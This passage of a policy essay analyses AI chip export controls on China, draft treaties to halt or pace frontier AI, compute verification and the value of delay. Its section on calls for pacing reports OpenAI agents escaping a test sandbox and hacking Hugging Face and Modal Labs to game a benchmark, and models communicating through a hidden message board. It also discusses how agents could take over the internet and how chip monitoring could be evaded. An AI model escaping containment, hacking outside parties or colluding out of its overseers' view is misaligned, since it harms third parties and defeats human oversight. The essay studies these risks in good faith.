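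A denial policy without smuggling or stockpiles would have been much stricter than the one that the United States has actually tried.

### The gap in computing power and the gap in models

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using nearly as much as Epoch AI counts in all of China. Chinese companies disclose little about individual sites, but the national total limits how large any site can be. The 60 or so very large data centres that Liang counted in July 2026 averaged about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, so ten of that size would have about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

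Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had been seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh as much as its rival is about 26 months behind in computing power. Chinese developers have therefore made up most of the difference in other ways.

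Chinese developers benefit from following, because they can borrow published methods, as DeepSeek did, and train on the output of better models. They also use rented and smuggled chips, which the 26-month figure may not count. Benchmarks may overstate Chinese models' abilities, because a model trained on another's answers often does better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

A shortage of chips may hurt China more in using AI than in training it. A country could train a model close to the best and still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent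 or less.

### How much of the gap the controls caused

Measuring the delay requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without controls. Nvidia's finance chief said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had usually provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China had a similar share of the world's AI computing power, it would have two to two and a half times as much as it does. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that gap amounts to a delay of nine to twelve months.

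That is longer than the measured gap of seven months, so the controls cannot have delayed China's best models by the full amount unless China would otherwise be ahead. More likely, copying made up for part of the loss. A delay of a few months in the best Chinese models seems a reasonable guess, with a larger effect on how widely China can use them. But this guess relies on an old sales figure and assumes that China's spending on chips would have kept pace with America's.

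China might have trailed the United States in AI even without the controls. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Amazon invested more than twice that in 2025 alone. Alibaba would presumably have spent more if it could have bought better chips, but its cloud business is also smaller than Amazon's. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips, which accounts for some of the shortfall. And Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the first rules could have had much effect on training.

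The timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to see. China could buy the H800 until October 2023, and chips stay useful for leading models for about four years, so even a strict limit would hurt only gradually. The gap between US and Chinese models did not clearly widen between 2023 and 2025, which could mean that the controls failed or that China would have caught up without them.

Chinese developers' own accounts are better evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but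 had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems.

None of this is evidence that the controls delayed the world's first AGI. Chips have been scarce since at least 2025, so many of the chips China did not get probably went to American buyers.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

A common objection to the controls is that they strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and its rivals, which then gain the money and experience to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

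Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, from 2015, led to a target of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand domestically by 2025. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington agreed to allow them, which is hard to explain if China wants its own chips only because it can't get American ones. But years of changing American rules had also given China good reason not to depend on Nvidia, so its reluctance in 2025 doesn't show what it would have done without the controls.

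Many companies in this debate would profit if their side won. Nvidia wants to sell to one of the world's largest markets and to keep Chinese programmers using its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for stricter controls, and his company competes with cheap Chinese models and needs many chips itself. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly backed a 2025 bill that would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones when buying chips. Huawei probably gains from the controls on Nvidia's chips and loses from those on chipmaking machines.

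Whether an embargo on Nvidia's chips helps Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they lack customers or chipmaking machines. An embargo would bring them customers if they need them, but if they already sell every chip they can make, refusing to sell H200s to China would bring Huawei few extra orders. SMIC's difficulties and the shortage of HBM suggest that production was the tighter limit in 2025 and 2026. If so, controls on machines slow Chinese self-sufficiency, and controls on chips do little to speed it up in the short run. Demand matters more in the longer run, because guaranteed orders make it easier to finance a factory, and programmers who have to use Huawei's software help to improve it.

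Chinese designers who can no longer use TSMC under the November 2026 rule will take their orders to SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei for scarce capacity. China would escape that limit if it could build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a working prototype that had not yet produced usable chips. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027, even 2028 would probably be too late to affect which country builds such AI first.

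## What a limit on every country would require

The first AGI will arrive later only if the leading countries slow down, and none of them would delay it much by acting alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer delay needs an agreement that covers every country able to build leading models, and each government will want proof that the others are keeping to it.

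### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the text of such an agreement. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The halt would have to begin before anyone built an AGI that could do AI research, because such a system could find ways around limits on hardware.

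The treaty's rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

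The upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. People could keep running those models, many of which are public, but the treaty would forbid training an old model further with more than 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large changes to it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit computation instead, using numbers they describe as guesses.

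The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site if necessary and register its chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

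The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size would take a long time to break the training rules. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers and running at half their top speed would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. But ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks, so the treaty treats chips as a single cluster if fast connections join them or they work together on one job.

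Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is far below the sizes they think agencies could find, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

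Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade finished chips fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, because a country could keep using the machines for years after leaving the treaty. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. The two governments could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could stockpile them and then withdraw.

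Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### Restricting research

Limits on hardware would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, one H100 could do work that takes 16 today after two and a half years. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

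The treaty would ban or supervise research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

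Tracking the people at the frontier looks feasible. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and inspectors could interview them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. A few people with ordinary computers and a new idea would be very hard to spot. As Barnett points out, watching human researchers also achieves far less once AI can do the research.

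### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council. They would be its only members at first, and either could veto a decision. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, so neither would have to rely on a neutral body. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could take stronger steps to disrupt the work. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases this might mean military force.

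Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. They warn that advances in AI could weaken it, and acknowledge that the political will did not exist.

The technical judgement may already be out of date. It relied on the view that, as of August 2025, running existing models would not speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If METR is right that AI has since sped up research at Anthropic, inspectors would also have to check what people use finished models for. Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than monitoring training, and perhaps impossible if AI advanced far enough.

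### Plan A: progress under supervision

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the group's default forecast and in 2040 under the plan. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its most basic, as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate leading AI so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead.

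The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. Those chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each country could inspect the other's sites. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop.

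According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group expects AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election and hopes that the winner will adopt the plan in 2029. In the early 2030s, both countries would let companies train more capable models, up to a shared limit that the countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They would then spend several years using systems at that level to work on alignment, keeping them in guarded data centres in case they were not trustworthy. Superintelligence would follow in about 2040 if the safety work had succeeded.

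Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down. Russia and the United States let New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons, expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI. One side might be secretly using the missing 1.5 percent of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden programme of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

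With the stock projected for the end of 2026, that 1.5 percent would let China hide about 80,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 570,000. On Barnett's figures, either country could probably train a leading model in secret with that many chips. China would have more to fear from the gap than the United States would.

A decade is still a plausible estimate, because a hidden project would have to do research as well as train one model. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a project with 1.5 percent of the original compute and all of the original research labour makes software progress at about 15 percent of the original pace, so a year's work would take nearly seven years. It would take longer if much of the labour came from AI, which also needs chips. But Plan A would require developers to publish their research, and a hidden project could read it too. The estimate also depends on how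 advanced AI is when the deal begins. If the best models could do most AI research by 2029, a decade looks too long.

### Whether monitoring would keep a deal together

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections cannot settle the main dispute, which is about relative power. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gets the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

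Monitoring is still useful despite Friedman's argument. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether governments sign an agreement at all can depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections in the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they don't give either side a reason to make those promises, or to keep them when breaking them would bring a large advantage.

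Plan A tries to supply that reason with "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat by each side to destroy the other's AI hardware if it breaks the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether this would deter anyone. Russia and the United States can both detect a missile launch, and each knows that the other can. But experts routinely disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, so a government might attack because of a false alarm or hesitate when the danger was real.

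Another objection is that if the deal collapsed, AI might progress faster than if nobody had signed it. Plan A lets the stock of chips grow while it holds back research, and Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to improving AI. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project suggests studying a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce.

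Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work even if both countries kept to it, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He prefers a complete shutdown, but Mowshowitz reports that Plan A rejects one as unstable and hard to win support for. Many other critics don't expect superintelligence soon, so they have little reason to accept either proposal.

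### Stopping production or supervising use

A simpler way to limit compute is to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on new production. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival governments could easily confirm that the factories had stopped producing the most advanced chips. Nobody would have to inspect a data centre or decide which computations are dangerous. One country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. Barnett et al. think a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without limits on research or existing chips.

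Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of decades depends on the hardware for dangerous AI not existing yet. That was easier to believe when they wrote in July 2025. The world's stock of AI compute has probably more than quadrupled since then, and developers have learned to do more with it. After a halt, developers would still have their existing chips, could take over chips from other uses, and could keep improving their algorithms, though more slowly. Without limits on research, a halt starting now would more likely gain years than decades.

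Rules on use, like those in the MIRI treaty and Plan A, apply to chips that companies already own. They would let people keep using existing AI, and governments could relax them quickly. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. A country that broke the rules could also restart AI development at once, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

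The choice between halting chip production and restricting how chips are used depends mainly on whether today's chips are enough to build the AI that people fear. If they are, a production halt alone would come too late, and governments would need rules on use. If they are not, the case for a halt is stronger, because it is easier to verify and leaves no growing stock of chips for a country to seize when the agreement ends. A halt would also make rules on use easier to enforce, since inspectors would have fewer chips to track.

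### What inspectors could establish

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing. But locating chips is much easier than finding out what they are used for. Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the methods were in 2025. "High" meant there were no technical obstacles, "medium" meant significant work remained, and "low" meant there was no working prototype.

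| What inspectors want to know | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whether a chip factory has shut down | High |
| Where manufacturers have sent their chips | High |
| Whether a known data centre has the chips it declared | High |
| How many chips a working factory makes, and of which design | Medium |
| Where a chip is now, according to the chip itself | Low |
| What a chip is computing, according to features built into it | Low |
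| Whether people are misusing home computers | Low |

Some of the chip-based methods had reached the prototype stage by 2026, but Barnett says they cannot yet withstand a government that wants to defeat them. Until they can, inspectors would need physical access. They could install cameras, measure a site's electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of its declared work to see whether the results matched. If that was not enough, the owner could switch the chips off while inspectors watched.

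Inspectors can sometimes tell training from inference by the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than inference, so a site with slow cables could run a large model but not train one efficiently. This test is becoming less useful because reinforcement learning, a form of training, consists largely of running a model many times. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also warns that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, is probably not enough.

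Inspectors may never be able to prove that a country has no secret data centre, especially if its armed forces refuse to admit foreigners. They may also never be able to prove that a developer has deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the largest public models, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training.

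### How governments could lose the option

Governments that do not want to restrain AI now may want to later, and in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what could make that impossible. He identifies 15 developments in four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Ways to cheat chip monitoring | Untracked existing chips; untracked production | – |
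| Weaker training thresholds | – | Training across scattered sites; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself |
| Loss of political support | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; changes in world politics | – |

The five nearly irreversible developments all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy, while chips can wear out and a government can change its mind about inspections. Dangerous models matter most because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres.

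Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more harmful one. By that standard, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the window may already be partly closed. But AI needs many chips to do research at a useful scale, so inspectors who monitored large data centres could still catch much of that work.

Barnett advises keeping chip production concentrated. He would allow exports of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later, and would encourage small buyers to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them. TSMC's new factories in Arizona broadly fit this advice, because inspectors would still be dealing with the same company in a country that any agreement would have to include. A separate Chinese supply chain is a bigger problem, because China would have to open it to inspectors and might do so only as part of a wider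 bargain.

### Preparing before a clear warning

Barnett wants governments to start preparing now because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Later events support him on this. Anthropic did not disclose how little computation most of its 2026 models had needed until after it had released them, so a government that relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have had no warning.

But a government cannot work out how much to spend from uncertainty alone. The same argument would have applied in 2016, and it will still apply if AI progress stalls. Preparation could also backfire because, as Barnett himself notes, states expecting a ban might hide chips in advance. And political leaders may be unwilling to act before a crisis. Alexander hopes Plan A will be ready when one comes, as the economist Milton Friedman thought policies should be.

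The strongest reason not to wait is how long preparation takes. If developing the monitoring equipment and gathering the chips took two years, AI's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in the meantime on METR's latest trend. If AI became dangerous at a horizon of 2,000 hours, governments would have to start preparing at 20 hours, and public models have already reached 27. The 2,000-hour figure is only an illustration and the trend may slow, but governments would still have to act on evidence from AI far weaker than the AI they feared.

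Governments that had not prepared could still act in an emergency by ordering data centres to switch off and letting foreign inspectors confirm that they had. That would need little new technology, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI, so leaders would be reluctant to do it and under pressure to end it quickly. Preparation would make a long restraint easier to sustain. Chip registers, reporting rules and research on monitoring cost little compared with a halt, and they would help to enforce export controls even if no treaty followed. Discouraging small buyers from owning chips is harder to justify in advance, because it would burden them even if governments never imposed a limit.

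## What extra years could buy

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to finish work that would otherwise come too late. In 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies began saying publicly that they might need more time, though most wanted slower progress and opposed a halt. An extra year or two would help some of the work they have in mind a great deal and some of it hardly at all.

### The calls for pacing

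On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They argued that no company or country could slow progress alone. OpenAI said in a statement that it expected the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

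A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

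Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. AI had improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

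Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because developers could not have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn from them.

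Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei would check compliance mainly through people inside the companies, and would not take chips away from American developers. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable and said that the United States should keep its export controls on China. He therefore supports both delaying China relative to the United States and having the leading companies slow down voluntarily.

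The sequel also gave the first figures for how much Anthropic would slow down. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remained once AI began improving itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's extra year or two. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers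 could go on using the previous model during each wait.

### What people would do with the time

Most proposals for using the extra time put alignment research first. Researchers would have to find a training method that works reliably and a way to confirm that it had worked. Anthropic researchers write on the company's alignment blog that solving this definitively "could easily take many years". They consider it unlikely that anyone will succeed well enough in time, and even less likely that anyone will know they have succeeded. Because a model can behave well for bad reasons, confirming success probably depends on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network do.

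Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow. A chip limit would therefore slow alignment research as well as the AI it is meant to make safe. A developer could protect this research by giving it a larger share of the remaining chips. If a developer used a tenth of its chips for safety research and a limit halved its supply, raising the share to a fifth would keep that research at full scale.

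A developer can also gain some of this time without losing any chips. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* treats a year's pause as a year's worth of resources spent on safety. A company could halt other work for a year and put everything into safety, or put half its compute and researchers into safety for two years, which would slow its progress by about a year.

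Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think humans are not clever enough to solve alignment and should use the extra time to enhance their own intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into software might be quicker with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A delay of a year or two would do little for either approach.

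Better tests would need to catch dangerous behaviour during training as well as in finished models. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. This is why the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company would look at training. A company can let them in within weeks, but they would need longer to work out what to look for.

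Security requires AI companies to stop thieves from taking their models and stop the models from getting out, and it requires everyone else to repair weak software before more capable AI finds the holes. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the idea of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A limit on all chips would hold back dangerous technologies without speeding up protective ones, but it would still help with repairs, because much of that work is installing updates and replacing old machines, which people can do without more AI chips.

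Legislatures would need time to write rules, and agencies would need time to hire people able to judge a company's evidence. Carlsmith wants developers to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party to decide whether they may proceed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

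Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how people should use AI. Voters would have to learn the choices and get a chance to vote on them. Elections happen on fixed dates, so the value of a short delay depends on when it falls. If AGI would otherwise arrive in late 2028, a few months' delay would let a newly elected American president take office first, but the same delay in 2029 would bring no new presidential vote.

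An international agreement needs time and willing governments. The AI Futures Project allows a year or two for developing monitoring equipment. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety soon after his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If the two governments are not negotiating, extra time does little to bring about an agreement, except by giving one of them a chance to change its mind.

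A chip limit helps lawmaking, diplomacy and software repairs more than it helps alignment research and testing. The first three mostly need time, so they gain nearly the whole delay. Alignment research and testing need chips and capable models to study, and a limit restricts both.

### How much risk a year has to remove

Carlsmith asks when a delay would be worthwhile if everyone obeyed it and could end it sensibly. He starts from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. Some of them die every year from causes a safe superintelligence might prevent, so a delay must reduce the risk from AI enough to outweigh those deaths.

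The condition can be written as

d > m × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, d is how far a year's delay lowers that chance, and m is the background risk of dying during the year. The factor (1 − p) appears because the year's wait only costs something in the cases where superintelligence would have turned out well. The formula is a close approximation when m is small, and it assumes, as Carlsmith does, that a safe superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely.

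About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith puts the annual risk of death from causes other than AI at 0.75 percent. If the risk from AI is 40 percent, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.45 percentage points to be worthwhile. With Bostrom's higher value for the annual risk, 2.5 percent, the delay must lower the risk from AI by 1.5 points. For the survival of civilisation, Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 percent a year from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the required reduction falls to 0.06 points. He thinks developers could easily achieve such reductions for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

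How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 40 percent and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile for about six years using Bostrom's figure, 11 using Carlsmith's figure for individuals and 20 using Carlsmith's figure for civilisation. The one-fifth rate is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. If research removed only a fiftieth each year, the first year would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points, too little to justify even one year's wait by Bostrom's figure.

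Carlsmith concludes from this that once the easy gains in safety have been made, a further year of delay may add more background risk than it removes in risk from AI. Many supporters of a pause would dislike this conclusion, since they sometimes want to keep a restriction until there is formal proof or near-total agreement that AI is safe. Societies do keep some restrictions for too long. Grace, who favours considering a slowdown, mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Carlsmith would prefer repeated decisions about whether to allow the next step to one long pause followed by a race.

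He also notes that the background risk may rise during a delay if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. This could make a late pause riskier than an early one.

### Whether time has turned into safety so far

The case for delay assumes that research lowers the risk, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) credits large language models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-3, with making new alignment experiments possible, including some that use language models in debates. But more experiments do not necessarily mean less risk, and Gloor did not think these were especially valuable.

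If AI does much of the alignment research, as Carlsmith hopes, far more of it could get done in a year than when people had to do it all. Gloor doubted this, expecting AI to speed up the parts of research that are easy to automate but not the core of the alignment problem. Anthropic's alignment researchers worry that training could appear to succeed when it hasn't. An extra year of automated research might solve the problems that people know how to measure and leave the hidden ones unsolved.

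The companies' own record is not encouraging. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but he acknowledges that it has had incidents like the Hugging Face one, though less severe. Years of safety work did not prevent them, so more years of the same work might not be enough.

But the same incidents also support a chip limit. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei believes that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage. If the agents' limited ability kept the harm small, then delaying more capable agents would keep it small for longer, even without progress on alignment.

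A moratorium in biology gives some reason for hope. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to pause their own work. They used the pause to draw up guidelines at the Asilomar conference that prohibited certain experiments, and then resumed their research. Grace cites this as an example of scientists slowing down out of caution. But they were a small group in one field and had much less to lose by waiting than AI companies do.

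### Early or late

If alignment researchers need capable models to study, a month's delay just before AGI may be worth more than a month's delay several years earlier. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 relies on this argument, which is less convincing for laws and treaties. A six-month pause in 2023 that delayed every later model by six months would have given alignment researchers no more time with the models of 2026, but it would have given governments six more months to prepare for them.

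Gloor gives three reasons against waiting for the critical period before slowing down. People may not recognise it. They also can't stay in it for as long as they like, because algorithms keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute. And slowing down too late can't be corrected, whereas slowing down too early might still turn out fine. In May 2023 Gloor thought it plausible that the critical period had already begun. Three and a half years later AI has not caused a catastrophe, which suggests how hard the period is to recognise, though Gloor's other two reasons do not depend on the date.

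A limit on new chip factories takes years to reduce supply, so governments would have to impose it well before they wanted AI to slow down. They could wait until then to impose a quota on finished chips or a limit on their use.

### If a limit ends suddenly

A common objection to slowing down is that it creates a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that builds up under a limit and causes a sudden jump in ability when the limit ends. The model from Whitfill and colleagues can give an estimate of the jump's size, if compute still drives progress as it does in the model. Suppose that a developer's research compute would normally quadruple each year and a limit lets it only double. Factories keep making chips, and a government stores the ones that developers may not have. After two years the developer has four times its original compute instead of 16 times. The government then releases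 the whole stockpile, and the developer's compute quadruples at once.

The limit has put the developer a year behind. The developer recovers about half of that lost progress as soon as it finishes a larger training run, and the rest gradually as it runs more experiments. If the time horizon starts at 27 hours, METR's latest trend implies that it would be about 270 hours after two years under the limit. If the larger run then takes three months, the horizon jumps to nearly 1,600 hours when the run finishes and reaches 2,000 about a month later.

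Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at 2,000 hours and that only models above 270 hours are useful for safety research. The table shows how many months each stage lasts, including when the limit doesn't start until 270 hours.

| Policy | From 27 to 270 hours | From 270 to 2,000 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| Two-year limit, then the stockpile released at once | 24 months | 4 months | 28 months |
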